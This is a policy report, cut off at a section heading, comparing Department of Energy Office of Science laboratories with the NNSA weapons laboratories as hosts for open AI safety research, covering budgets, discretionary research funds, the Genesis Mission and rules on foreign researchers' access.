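# Office of Science laboratories and nuclear weapons laboratories as hosts for open AI safety research

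## The two kinds of laboratory and what open safety research needs

The United States Department of Energy owns seventeen national laboratories. Its Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research, oversees ten of them. The three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the department that is responsible for nuclear weapons. The other four work on particular energy sources or on environmental clean-up and matter less here. According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), the department operated the world's three fastest supercomputers in September 2025. One was at Livermore, and the other two were at Oak Ridge and Argonne, which are Office of Science laboratories.

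AI safety research is work to understand AI systems, test them, or align them, which means getting them to pursue the goals their developers intend. In open safety research, the researchers plan to publish their methods, code and results so that outsiders can check them. Some of this work needs more computing power than a university can usually supply, so the Department of Energy's laboratories are obvious candidates to host it, though it is less clear which kind of laboratory would be better.

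### Who owns the laboratories and who runs them

At sixteen of the seventeen national laboratories, the government owns the site and equipment while a contractor employs the staff and manages the work. The government runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, itself. The contractor arrangement grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Marcy Gallo, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, explains in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) that many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to a contractor, which makes it easier to recruit scientists. As federally funded research and development centres, the contractor-run laboratories must operate objectively and independently under federal procurement rules, and disclose their activities fully to the agency that sponsors them. Contracts last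 up to five years, and the agency can renew them. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an Office of Science laboratory in Washington State, has worked under the same contract since 1964.

The department still keeps a good deal of control. Federal employees in an office at each site supervise daily operations. According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*, a yearly appraisal at the ten Office of Science laboratories determines the contractor's fee and whether it can earn extra years on the contract. Gallo cites a 2013 complaint from three think tanks with rather different politics, including the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, that the department's long chain of command was approving in advance decisions that belonged to research teams and laboratory managers.

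Contractors run both kinds of laboratory, so any difference in how well the two kinds would treat a safety project has to come from their overseers, their funding and the other work on their sites.

### Six laboratories

The National Laboratories' *At a Glance* (2025) profiles the laboratories with figures for fiscal year 2023 that show their scale. The figures include the number of facility users, who are outside researchers using a laboratory's large instruments and computers. At Office of Science laboratories, these users can bring funding from other agencies or the private sector, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024). This matters for a safety project backed by a foundation or a university.

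**Oak Ridge**, in Tennessee, began in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project and is now the department's largest multiprogram science and energy laboratory, with about 6,500 staff and 3,672 facility users. Its researchers study materials, run two powerful neutron sources and produce isotopes. They also operate Frontier, the first supercomputer to pass a billion billion calculations per second, and have used it to develop software for training a language model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Most of the laboratory's current AI work applies AI to other sciences. In MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, computer scientist Oscar Hernandez describes using a Google system to speed up scientific code on Frontier.

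**Argonne**, outside Chicago, has about 4,000 staff and had 7,135 facility users. Many of them come to examine materials in fine detail with its X-ray source, and others use Aurora, its largest supercomputer. A company tied to the University of Chicago runs the laboratory. *Argonne to Lead AI Research Projects*, a 2026 release from the laboratory, describes projects ranging from nuclear fuel recycling to flood forecasts and quantum sensors. The closest to AI safety is a plan for trustworthy AI infrastructure to manage experiments.

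**Berkeley**, which the University of California runs, was founded in 1931, before the atomic bomb. It has about 3,800 staff, fewer than Argonne, but far more facility users (16,350). They use its computing centre, its network for moving scientific data, and its instruments for chemistry, materials and genomics.

**Los Alamos**, in New Mexico, designs nuclear weapons and makes parts for them. It has about 11,600 staff and the only full-service plutonium fabrication plant in the country. Weapons account for 84 percent of its requested 2026 budget, according to *Los Alamos National Laboratory FY 2026 Congressional Budget Request* (2025), a chart by the watchdog group Nuclear Watch New Mexico. Even so, 1,109 outside researchers used its facilities in 2023, and a small drug-delivery company has worked with its scientists to design new proteins using the laboratory's supercomputers and AI.

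**Livermore**, in California, has been the second weapons design laboratory since 1952. *Science and Technology on a Mission* (Antoun, 2026), a presentation by one of its programme managers, puts the laboratory at about 9,340 employees and $3.7 billion a year, and lists "model safety and trust" as part of the laboratory's AI work. Livermore has the world's most energetic laser and the supercomputer El Capitan, which it uses to simulate weapons. It is also a leading contributor to open-source software for supercomputers, including the package manager Spack.

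**Sandia**, with main sites in Albuquerque and Livermore, engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads. It also does more work for the military services than the other two weapons laboratories do. A Honeywell subsidiary manages it. Its total funding was about $5.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Facts & Figures* (2026).

### Three safety projects

Safety projects can need very different things from a laboratory, as three examples show.

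Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained model computes internally. Open-weight models are the easiest to study because anyone can download their trained parameters. A researcher feeds such a model many prompts, records the numbers that pass between its layers, and looks for a pattern that goes with some behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. The researcher then changes the pattern and checks whether the behaviour changes too. Without this step, the pattern could be a coincidence. Even with it, the explanation can be wrong, because the effect may hold only for the prompts the team chose, or a different mechanism may fit the data equally well. Other researchers can find such mistakes fairly easily by downloading the same model, but they also need the code and the prompts. A result kept inside a laboratory misses most of the checking that would make it credible.

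Training experiments are harder to check. Suppose a team wants to know whether a method that reduces deception in small models still works in large ones. It would train models at several sizes, with and without the method, keep everything else the same, and test them all. It would need to repeat at least some of the runs, because two training runs can differ by chance. At the larger sizes, this can occupy thousands of processors for weeks. Few outsiders could repeat the experiment on their own equipment, so the team has to publish the training data, the logs, and copies of the models saved at intervals along with its paper. Someone else then needs time on a comparable machine to repeat at least one of the large runs, so replication depends on the laboratory admitting outside researchers as well as releasing these materials.

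The third example is a test of whether a model would give dangerous help to someone trying to build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. Testers write questions, collect the model's answers, and ask experts to judge whether those answers would help a weapon-builder make progress. For nuclear weapons, the experts need to know which answers are correct. Much of that knowledge is secret, and the marking scheme would be dangerous if it leaked. The department's AI strategy describes AI models for nuclear nonproliferation that support work "in secure settings" and calls them critical for assessing the nuclear-related risks of outside companies' models. A weapons laboratory is well placed to run this kind of test, unlike an ordinary university group. The testers can publish an outline of the method and the overall finding, but only another team with security clearances could replicate the work.

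The division between the examples is somewhat blurred. A study of how a model refuses harmful requests may also show readers how to switch the refusals off, and tests for biological weapons draw heavily on knowledge that is sensitive but not secret. Open safety research will therefore sometimes need careful review before publication. The case for publishing interpretability and training work is that outsiders' checks are usually worth more than secrecy, so it allows for exceptions.

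### What a host must protect

A host is the laboratory that supplies a project with computers, staff, rules and a chain of command. For the interpretability and training projects to succeed, the host would have to protect four things.

One thing open safety research needs is the freedom to choose its questions. Interpretability researchers follow whatever they find, and their funders may not welcome it. The risk is fairly concrete because the Department of Energy is becoming an AI developer and partner as well as a sponsor of science. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives* reports that the department has asked industry and academia for advice on building open-weight models for science, and Antoun lists continuing discussions with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies. A safety team might want to study those same models, and whether it can depends mainly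 on who funds the work and for what purpose. Outside money may help, but only up to a point. Gallo notes that once outside work at an Office of Science laboratory passes a certain level relative to the laboratory's operating budget, the department requires an in-depth review before approving it.

A team's choice of collaborators depends mostly on security, meaning who may enter the site, who may log in to the machine remotely, and how long the checks take. A good interpretability team might include a student, a foreign citizen and an engineer from an AI company, and the group best placed to replicate its work might be abroad. A host that lets researchers choose their own question can still make the project impossible by keeping out half the team.

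Freedom to publish depends on release review, the check for classified, export-controlled or otherwise restricted content before a paper or piece of code leaves a laboratory. A short review that looks only for such content delays an open project little, but an open-ended one could hold up findings until they have lost much of their interest, because new models appear every few months and replace the ones studied. The review has to cover code and trained models as well as papers so that outsiders can rerun the work.

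Continued access to the machine matters most for the training experiments, where losing the computer halfway through can waste all the work done so far. Access depends chiefly on mission control, the power to decide and change what a laboratory's people and machines work on. An urgent weapons programme, or a new scientific priority at an Office of Science laboratory, could displace a safety project. Trouble elsewhere on the site can also interrupt access. Gallo recounts how mishandled classified data and a laser accident that partly blinded a student closed Los Alamos for seven months in 2004, at a cost of $370 million. A safety team there would presumably have stopped work too.

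These matches are approximate. Whoever controls the mission can also change the question, and a budget cut can end access to a machine, just as an order can. A team testing whether models can help with nuclear weapons would rank the four differently. It could give up much of its freedom to publish and choose only cleared collaborators, but it would still need to report a bad result about a favoured model.

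### A difference of degree

The office that oversees a laboratory does not determine how open a given project will be. Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest both hold classified work. Oak Ridge's profile lists an experiment on centrifuges for enriching uranium, a technology whose details the government keeps secret, and Pacific Northwest has large programmes in nonproliferation and cybersecurity. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers* shows that the Defense Department paid for about 15 percent of Pacific Northwest's federal research in fiscal year 2025, against 4 percent at Oak Ridge and 3 percent at Los Alamos. The Los Alamos figure leaves out the laboratory's weapons money, which comes from the Department of Energy, and none of these figures separates secret work from open work.

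The weapons laboratories also do plenty of open research. Livermore and Los Alamos both run unclassified supercomputers, including Livermore's Tuolumne. Los Alamos had more than three times as many facility users in 2023 as Pacific Northwest, which had 312. The Genesis Mission, a programme that began in November 2025 to join all seventeen laboratories in one AI platform, may make the two kinds of laboratory even harder to distinguish. However, Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, describes the NNSA's part in it as focused on classified AI. A safety team would therefore do well to ask about the particular machine, building and funder as well as the laboratory.

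Each type of evidence for choosing between the two kinds of laboratory has its own weakness. Budgets, statutes, contracts and access rules show who has the formal power to redirect a project or hold back a paper, but not how often anyone uses it. Histories of individual supercomputers are better for that, since they record what happened when open research and weapons work were competing for the same machine. Review panels and historians describe how scientists fared when security tightened. Many of the panels met after a scandal, so their reports probably describe bad years better than ordinary ones. Statistical studies can estimate how much secrecy or restricted access reduces later research, but they mostly concern other fields, and applying them to AI takes some judgement. AI safety projects that the laboratories have already carried out are the most direct evidence available, but there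 are few of them, and a project that a laboratory classified or quietly dropped may leave no public trace. Proposals about where to place safety research offer reasons and objections more than measurements, and some come from institutions that would receive the money.

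## Budgets, statutes and contracts: who pays and who sets the mission

Congress funds both kinds of laboratory through separate lines of the same yearly energy and water bill. For fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, the Office of Science had $8.4 billion and the NNSA had $25.4 billion. The president's request for 2027 would cut the Office of Science to $7.1 billion and raise the NNSA to $32.8 billion. Congress had accepted neither figure by November 2026. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, the laboratories were still working at 2026 spending levels, under a stopgap funding measure due to expire on 11 December.

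### The two budgets

The figures below are in millions of dollars and come from budget tables that the Department of Energy published with its 2027 request. The last row covers only one laboratory.

| Budget line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | 8,240 | 8,250 | 7,139 |
| of which Advanced Scientific Computing Research | 1,036 | 1,116 | 1,104 |
| NNSA | 24,135 | 25,404 | 32,802 |
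| of which Weapons Activities | 19,293 | 20,378 | 27,441 |
| Advanced Simulation and Computing at Livermore | 297 | 238 | 233 |

The Department of Energy's 2026 figure for the Office of Science is $150 million below the $8.4 billion that the House Appropriations Committee reports, because the department subtracts money left over from earlier years.

Congress has so far resisted the cuts. Zhang (2026) notes in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the White House asked for a similar cut, 14 percent, the previous year. Congress instead gave the Office of Science $160 million more than in 2025. The president signed that bill on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year it covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee has proposed $8.525 billion for the Office of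 Science and $27.07 billion for the NNSA. If the final law looks like the House bill, the Office of Science will grow by about 1.5 percent and the NNSA by about 6.6 percent, a much smaller difference than the requests suggest. Still, anyone planning a three-year training experiment at an Office of Science laboratory would face the threat of a cut each spring, and quite possibly a late budget in the autumn.

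Much of the NNSA's proposed budget increase would do little for research. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) shows that almost $3.5 billion of the $7.4 billion increase would go to modernising the production of weapons parts, including plutonium cores. Funding for weapons research, technology and engineering would rise from $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion. The NNSA also asked to end $100 million in funding for academic programmes, though the Senate Armed Services Committee wants to keep some of it. Funding for research on detecting foreign nuclear weapons programmes, which might cover tests of whether AI models help someone build a nuclear weapon, would stay almost flat at $819 million.

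Funding for computing has diverged from the totals. Advanced Scientific Computing Research is the division of the Office of Science that runs the supercomputers at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley and also funds research in mathematics and computer science. The 2027 request would cut its budget by only 1 percent. The supercomputers would be fine, but funding for researchers would fall much further, leaving fewer people to use the machines for new kinds of computer science. According to AAU, an association of research universities, the division's research lines would fall by 31 percent, from $160 million to $110 million. Computer science alone would drop from $85 million to $51 million.

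The NNSA's counterpart is Advanced Simulation and Computing, which pays for the machines and software that simulate nuclear weapons. Department of Energy (2026) tables show the programme's funding at Livermore falling by a fifth between 2025 and 2026, while the NNSA's total budget rose. Some of that drop may reflect the end of spending on a new machine. A growing weapons budget does not guarantee more computing money at a weapons laboratory, let alone more spare computer time for outsiders.

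Congress also funded AI outside the annual spending bills. The budget law of July 2025 gave the department $150 million to work towards self-improving AI models for science and engineering, mainly by cleaning up scientific data, according to Zhang (2025) in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. It gave the NNSA another $115 million to speed up its missions with AI, a small sum beside the $3.9 billion the law provided for the NNSA's weapons account. Neither sum was specifically for safety research, but a team could reasonably argue that testing a self-improving model is part of building one.

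### What the sponsors buy at each laboratory

At a weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos, one customer dominates the budget. At Livermore, weapons research, technology and engineering alone brought in about $1.2 billion in 2026, roughly a third of the laboratory's income. That included $518 million for fusion experiments with its giant laser, $340 million for assessing the science of existing weapons and $238 million for simulation and computing. A safety project there would be a very small customer by comparison. It might benefit from the buildings, power supply and specialists that the weapons programme has already paid for, but it would have little influence if the programme needed any of them back.

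Office of Science laboratories have a wider range of sponsors, which gives a safety team more potential funders. Pacific Northwest and Oak Ridge work for the Defense Department and the Energy Department's energy offices as well as the Office of Science. But this does not protect a laboratory from a president who dislikes several of its sponsors at once. *How Chris Wright is remaking the national labs* (Dabbs and Marshall, 2025) found that the 2026 request would have cut Pacific Northwest's budget by more than 30 percent and eliminated funding for its hydrogen and renewable energy programmes. The same request raised the budgets of Los Alamos and Livermore. Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, put the total cut across all the laboratories at $2.75 billion and the possible job losses at more than 7,700.

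The 2027 request follows the same pattern within the Office of Science. Biological and environmental research would lose 54 percent of its budget, while fusion would lose 6 percent. Officials would probably protect AI safety research if they saw it as part of making AI reliable for science, but they might not if they thought it would slow AI down.

### The money a director can spend freely

A team with no sponsor would probably start with Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), a capped share of a laboratory's budget that its director may spend on research of the laboratory's choosing. The laboratory raises the money by adding a small charge to the cost of its other work, much as a university adds overhead to a grant, and pools the proceeds. Congress does not appropriate LDRD money separately.

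Each year staff propose projects, reviewers rank them and the director chooses which to fund. The department approves the overall plan, and its office at the site must agree to each project before spending begins. Under the department's rules, a project normally lasts no more than three years, and a laboratory cannot use the fund to top up work that a sponsor already pays for. These rules suit a new idea in interpretability fairly well but are a poor fit for a permanent safety group, which would need to find another sponsor after its first project.

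Congress requires the weapons laboratories to devote between 5 and 7 percent of the money the department gives them for national security work to laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD). Office of Science laboratories have a 6 percent ceiling and no minimum, so a director there could in principle offer no LDRD money.

Suppose a laboratory receives $1 billion in a year and its director sets the fund at 5 percent, or $50 million. A sponsor who sends $2 million for a flood model contributes $100,000 of it to the fund, whether or not the sponsor cares about the projects it supports. A safety team asking for $1.5 million a year would need 3 percent of the fund. At an Office of Science laboratory of this size, the director could raise the fund to $60 million or cut it to zero. At a weapons laboratory where $800 million of the $1 billion was for national security, the law would require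 a fund of at least $40 million and allow up to $56 million.

The fund also grows and shrinks with the laboratory's income. If the Office of Science laboratory in the example lost 13.5 percent of its income, the cut the 2027 request proposes for the whole office, and kept the same rate, its fund would fall from $50 million to about $43 million. The director would have less discretionary money just when sponsors were dropping projects and more staff were asking for it.

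The LDRD floor and ceiling for the weapons laboratories used to be in section 2791 of title 50 of the United States Code, but the defence act for fiscal year 2026 moved a body of nuclear provisions from title 50 to title 10. For instance, the old section 2533 is marked as repealed in the Code, and the Congressional Research Service now cites the rule on making plutonium cores as section 6128 of title 10. Older references to the LDRD section are therefore unreliable, and title 10 is the place to look for the current text.

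The required link to the mission also differs. Section 2791 described LDRD at the weapons laboratories as creative work that keeps a laboratory strong in defence-related sciences. At an Office of Science laboratory, a project has to serve the department's broader missions, which include basic science. An interpretability project easily meets that broader test. At a weapons laboratory, researchers would need to justify the project on defence grounds, which should not be hard when the laboratory itself wants to rely on AI. But having to make that case could nudge them towards the models and failures that weapons designers care about.

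The weapons laboratories have a stronger guarantee that LDRD money will exist, while the Office of Science laboratories have a looser test for spending it. For a small project, the stronger guarantee may well matter more.

### Who can change the work

A director has much less freedom with the other 93 to 95 percent of the budget. At an Office of Science laboratory, programme managers at headquarters control most of it. They invite proposals in their field, send the laboratory money for agreed work, and decide whether to renew the funding. A safety project funded by Advanced Scientific Computing Research would depend on a few people there. These managers are usually scientists and rely on outside reviewers, so a good publication record should help a project at renewal, but they can also lose interest or lose their own budget.

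Their offices are not very stable. In late 2025 the department created a separate Office of AI and Quantum. Cho reported that scientists feared the new office would take parts of the Office of Science, which one observer thought might be left as an "office of misfit research". The department had not moved any Office of Science programmes by April 2026, according to Zhang. It did decide to merge two of the physics divisions, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that it had already combined six scientific advisory committees into one. Through those committees, scientists in each field had advised the department on what to fund. With only one committee, researchers in a small field such as AI safety will probably find it harder to be heard.

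The weapons laboratories have a separate chain of command, which Congress created with the NNSA Act of 1999 after an espionage scandal. Under the act, the NNSA's employees and contractors answer to its Administrator, and through the Administrator to the Energy Secretary. No other official in the department can direct their NNSA work. The Office of Science can pay for a project at Livermore, but it cannot order Livermore to keep a machine free for that project. Likewise, an NNSA official has no authority to take over a machine at Argonne for weapons work. The Energy Secretary or Congress could try to arrange a takeover, but the request would have to be made above the level of both agencies and would be hard to keep quiet. This separation gives open safety research a small safeguard.

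Each overseer can also steer its contractors through yearly appraisals, which affect their fees. The Office of Science grades its contractors on eight goals, from scientific results to security, and the divisions that fund the research grade its quality. The NNSA judges its contractors first on delivering nuclear weapons work, with science as a separate goal. A strong paper on AI deception could slightly raise the science grade at either kind of laboratory, but a late warhead part would cost a weapons contractor far more in fees than the paper could earn.

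Congress can redirect a laboratory's work without its managers' agreement. A 2002 law transferred the advanced scientific computing research programme at Livermore to the new Department of Homeland Security, according to the notes to the U.S. Code. Control of open research at a weapons laboratory changed because national priorities had shifted after the attacks of September 2001.

Presidents can act faster. The Congressional Research Service reports that an executive order in May 2025 halted an NNSA programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium. In July 2026 the White House told science agencies to build its priorities into their next budget requests, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). Officials may also redirect money after Congress provides it. AIP's *The Week of March 2, 2026* (2026) reports that two senior Democrats accused the department of moving hundreds of millions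 of dollars from clean energy research to industries the president favoured. They pointed to $146.5 million of 2025 money offered for geothermal grants, when Congress had provided $118 million, and asked the Government Accountability Office to rule whether this was legal.

### The Genesis Mission

Executive Order 14363 of 24 November 2025 is the largest recent use of presidential power over the laboratories. It put the Energy Secretary in charge of the Genesis Mission. The mission's shared AI platform will be used to train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments.

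The order's security clauses could affect open research at every laboratory that joins. They require the platform to meet classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity standards. Outside collaborators must follow common rules on access to data, models and computers, including export controls, and the department must vet anyone who wants to use these resources. A 2026 Department of Energy presentation describes a group of experts from across the department planning how to vet users. A safety team at Oak Ridge could therefore face stricter checks for a Genesis project than for an ordinary project there.

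The order provided no funding. The department announced the first awards, totaling $320 million, in December 2025, and insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) attributes them to the 2025 budget law and other appropriations. Argonne received $30 million for a consortium that builds AI models, and four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will distribute models and data to researchers.

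A $293 million competition followed in March 2026. Small teams could win $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and large teams $6 million to $15 million over three years. In July the department chose 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*. Berkeley leads 13 of the projects and Los Alamos seven.

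The department added 12 large projects in October, worth $159 million. Universities lead seven of them, a fusion company leads one, and four Office of Science laboratories (Argonne, Berkeley, Fermilab and Oak Ridge) lead the rest. Together with six more small awards, they brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science* puts the combined cost of all 297 at $434 million.

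The competition did not list AI safety as a topic. The closest topics were AI for scientific reasoning and the cybersecurity of AI-driven research. Argonne's consortium looks more promising because it has teams for model evaluation and for safety and security. It also has a team for AI self-improvement. A safety researcher could do useful work there, although the consortium would be building the systems being tested.

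More than 15 other agencies have since joined the Genesis Mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Defense Department expects to commit over $1.5 billion across two years, according to AIP, so military funding may come to rival the Energy Department's. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing centre, said in October that it intended to join the Genesis consortium, The Vanguard USA's *DOE picks 67 early career scientists for $96M in awards* (2026) reports. This could bring government AI testers closer to the laboratories' machines, though joining would not by itself fund any tests.

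### Company pledges and the Anthropic dispute

Eleven companies pledged a combined $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing in October 2026. MeriTalk lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. The other six pledged between $50 million and $100 million each. Much of this is access to the companies' own products, so researchers cannot spend it on salaries. A safety team might welcome free use of a leading model, but the team would then depend on the company whose model it was testing.

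Anthropic's place on the list is notable because, by mid-March 2026, the Genesis Mission website no longer listed the company as a collaborator. Anthropic had been among the first companies to join the mission, but in late February it fell into a dispute with the Defense Department, and a governmentwide ban on its technology followed. Anthropic sued. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*, the Energy Department said it was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology, as the president had directed.

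The October pledge suggests that the break did not last, at least for Genesis, but it does not show which laboratories stopped using Anthropic's models in the meantime, or for how long. The review covered the whole department, so a team halfway through a study of an Anthropic model could have lost access to it at an Office of Science laboratory such as Berkeley as easily as at a weapons laboratory such as Livermore. Open-weight models reduce this risk, because a team that has downloaded one does not need the developer's continued service.

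### Whether Genesis took money from other research

Some critics say that the Genesis Mission takes money from other science. *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, an article by Granted AI, a company that sells help with grant applications, claims that the programme has no new appropriations and draws on the existing Office of Science budget. The first claim is wrong, because the 2025 law provided $150 million. The second is more plausible. The December awards alone came to more than twice that sum, so at least some of the money must have come from ordinary budgets.

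Relabelling explains part of it. Zhang found that the December awards included programmes the department had planned earlier, some of them open to applicants since 2024. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative ASCR* also describes Advanced Scientific Computing Research's regular investments as underpinning Genesis. Relabelled money may still pay for the same research. Even so, AAU calculates that the Office of Science's support for fundamental research fell by $200 million, or 5 percent, in three years, which is roughly what one would expect if AI projects were crowding out others.

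In AIP's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science and leader of the Genesis Mission, disputed reports that research funds had been diverted. He has also argued that Genesis needs more money. The evidence for a shift in priorities is stronger than the evidence that Genesis took money from particular projects.

For *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, Riddle (2026) interviewed Farren Isaacs, a Yale biologist who learned in January that a federal programme he relied on was ending. He wrote a Genesis proposal instead, and won. He adjusted easily because his laboratory already used AI to design genomes. A safety researcher could make a similar move, but would have to present the work as a way of speeding up science.

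Congress may limit Genesis. Both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Office of AI and Quantum, which was to support new AI machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne with money originally meant for hydrogen projects. A Senate draft for 2027 would cap Genesis work at about $468 million across three of the department's offices. Gil wants Congress to write the mission into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Until it does, the next president could end Genesis with another executive order.

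### One mission, two sets of funders

Genesis brings the two kinds of laboratory closer together in some ways. Teams from both are jointly building the core of the platform. FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals* reports that Gil meets all the laboratory directors every week, so the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia regularly meet an official who has no authority over their weapons work. He told Congress that the one failure he feared was moving too slowly.

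Funding remains separate. The Office of Science pays for the American Science Cloud and Argonne's model consortium, while the NNSA pays for its own teams and is handling the security-related challenges outside the $293 million competition. The science cloud's first infrastructure partners include Oak Ridge, Argonne, Berkeley and Pacific Northwest, but none of the weapons laboratories. Gil expects some Genesis models to have open weights and others to be classified. The funding split suggests that most of the open models will be at Office of Science laboratories and most of the classified ones at weapons laboratories.

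Genesis has so far narrowed the gap between the Office of Science and weapons laboratories more in management than in funding or openness. If the gap narrows further, the Office of Science laboratories may change more than the weapons laboratories, because a shared platform needs rules that its most security-conscious members can accept, and it is easier to add vetting at Argonne than to remove it at Los Alamos. The Office of Science's separate budget would protect a safety project from weapons priorities, but it would not exempt the project's members from stricter checks on a shared platform.

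## Written rules on who may enter and what may be published

The main rules for foreign researchers at both kinds of laboratory come from the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program*, an order dated 31 March 2026. It applies to anyone without US citizenship, including permanent residents, who wants to enter a site, log in to its computers remotely or see unpublished technical information. However, federal law bars citizens of four countries from the weapons laboratories, and the order exempts outside users of Office of Science facilities from some checks. The NNSA Administrator can also add rules for the weapons laboratories unless the Energy Secretary objects.

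### Approval for foreign researchers

Each foreign researcher needs a host at the laboratory. The access request must state what the visitor will work on, which parts of the site they will enter and which department programme the work helps. An AI safety project with no obvious programme behind it could have difficulty meeting the last requirement, although a host could perhaps tie it to the Genesis Mission. Visitors also supply a CV covering every job since the age of 18. Those from "countries of risk", a category that includes China and Russia, fill in a longer questionnaire instead.

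The head of the department's office at the site makes the decision or delegates it to the laboratory director, so most requests do not have to go to Washington. Many applicants also need an indices check, a search of FBI and intelligence records for signs of crime or espionage. The department recommends filing the request at least 45 days before the visit, and Congress has said that a check should take no more than 15 days. Both numbers are targets, and actual waits may be quite different.

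The table shows how the rules would treat four researchers who want to do unclassified work on a non-sensitive subject in an ordinary part of the site.

| Researcher | Outside user of an Office of Science facility | Visitor to a weapons laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No foreign-national approval | No foreign-national approval |
| Citizen of a country not on the sensitive list | Approval for up to four years, with no indices check | The same |
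| Citizen of a sensitive country that is not a country of risk | Approval for up to two years; the check can finish after work begins | Approval for up to two years; the check must finish first |
| Chinese citizen without US permanent residence | Approval for up to two years; the check must finish first | No entry to non-public areas without a waiver |

Researchers from countries of risk face a further review if their subject is listed as restricted on the Science and Technology Risk Matrix, the department's guide to sensitive technologies. The laboratory and the department's site office must first agree that the request is worth pursuing. The laboratory then explains how the visit would benefit the United States, counterintelligence staff vet the researcher, and an under secretary makes the final decision.

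Outside users of Office of Science facilities, including the supercomputers at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley, do not need the matrix review. This exemption could help an AI project a lot, since AI is a subject the matrix might restrict. But it covers only people working under a user agreement, the standard contract for visiting researchers. A Chinese postdoc whom Argonne hired to run the same experiment would need the full review if the matrix restricted the subject.

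Iranian and North Korean researchers face stricter approval rules at any laboratory because the US government lists both countries as state sponsors of terrorism. The Energy Secretary or one of a few senior officials must approve an applicant's first request unless the applicant is a permanent resident.

A researcher's employer can matter as much as their citizenship. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions for DOE O 142.3B Change 1*, which accompanied the previous version of the order, gives the example of someone from a non-sensitive country who works for a university in a country of risk. The laboratory must treat that person as a national of the country of risk. The 2026 order likewise applies the strictest rule that fits any of a researcher's affiliations.

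The rules also limit who can lead a team. A citizen of a sensitive country cannot directly supervise a contractor employee with a security clearance unless a senior department official grants a waiver, which lasts two years. A professor from such a country could therefore lead a group of students at Livermore more easily than a group that included the laboratory's own cleared staff. The same restriction applies at Oak Ridge, but fewer people on an open computing project there are likely to have clearances.

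Approval can also end early. If the laboratory learns something new and relevant about a foreign researcher, it has 30 days to decide whether to continue, suspend or revoke access. A suspension can last another 45 days before the final decision. If a training experiment depends on one foreign engineer, two and a half months of uncertainty could damage it as much as a refusal.

### The ban at the weapons laboratories

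Since 15 April 2025, federal law has barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public parts of the weapons laboratories. The ban began as section 3112 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. It was codified at 50 U.S.C. § 2652 and later moved to 10 U.S.C. § 6222.

The Energy Secretary, acting through the NNSA's Administrator, can waive the ban for one person at a time. At least 30 days before the visit, the Secretary must certify to Congress that the visit serves national security and that the visitor will see no secret information. The Secretary must also certify that the department has consulted other agencies about the risks, and that the background check found no unreported military or intelligence ties. A laboratory might go through this process for a visitor it badly needed, but probably not for a doctoral student in interpretability.

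The law leaves some room for open research because it allows permanent residents to enter and covers only facilities that directly support the NNSA's work. Ambrose (2024) explains in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* that Congress expected the department to be able to partition places that serve both weapons and basic research, such as the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser. A building for open computing might qualify for the same treatment.

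The department's 2026 order describes the ban more broadly than the law does, applying it to "any facility" of the three laboratories. The order's paragraph on the ban also leaves out the exceptions for permanent residents and for areas unrelated to the NNSA's work. The department may have meant only to summarise the law, but it could also be stricter, because the law does not oblige it to admit anyone. A Chinese citizen with a green card should get a clear answer from the laboratory on whether the ban applies before joining a project there.

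It is also unclear whether the law covers remote work. The law governs admission to places, so it may not stop a Chinese citizen in Boston from logging in to an unclassified machine at Livermore. But the ordinary approval process still covers remote access, and a laboratory could use it to refuse.

### Attempts to extend the ban

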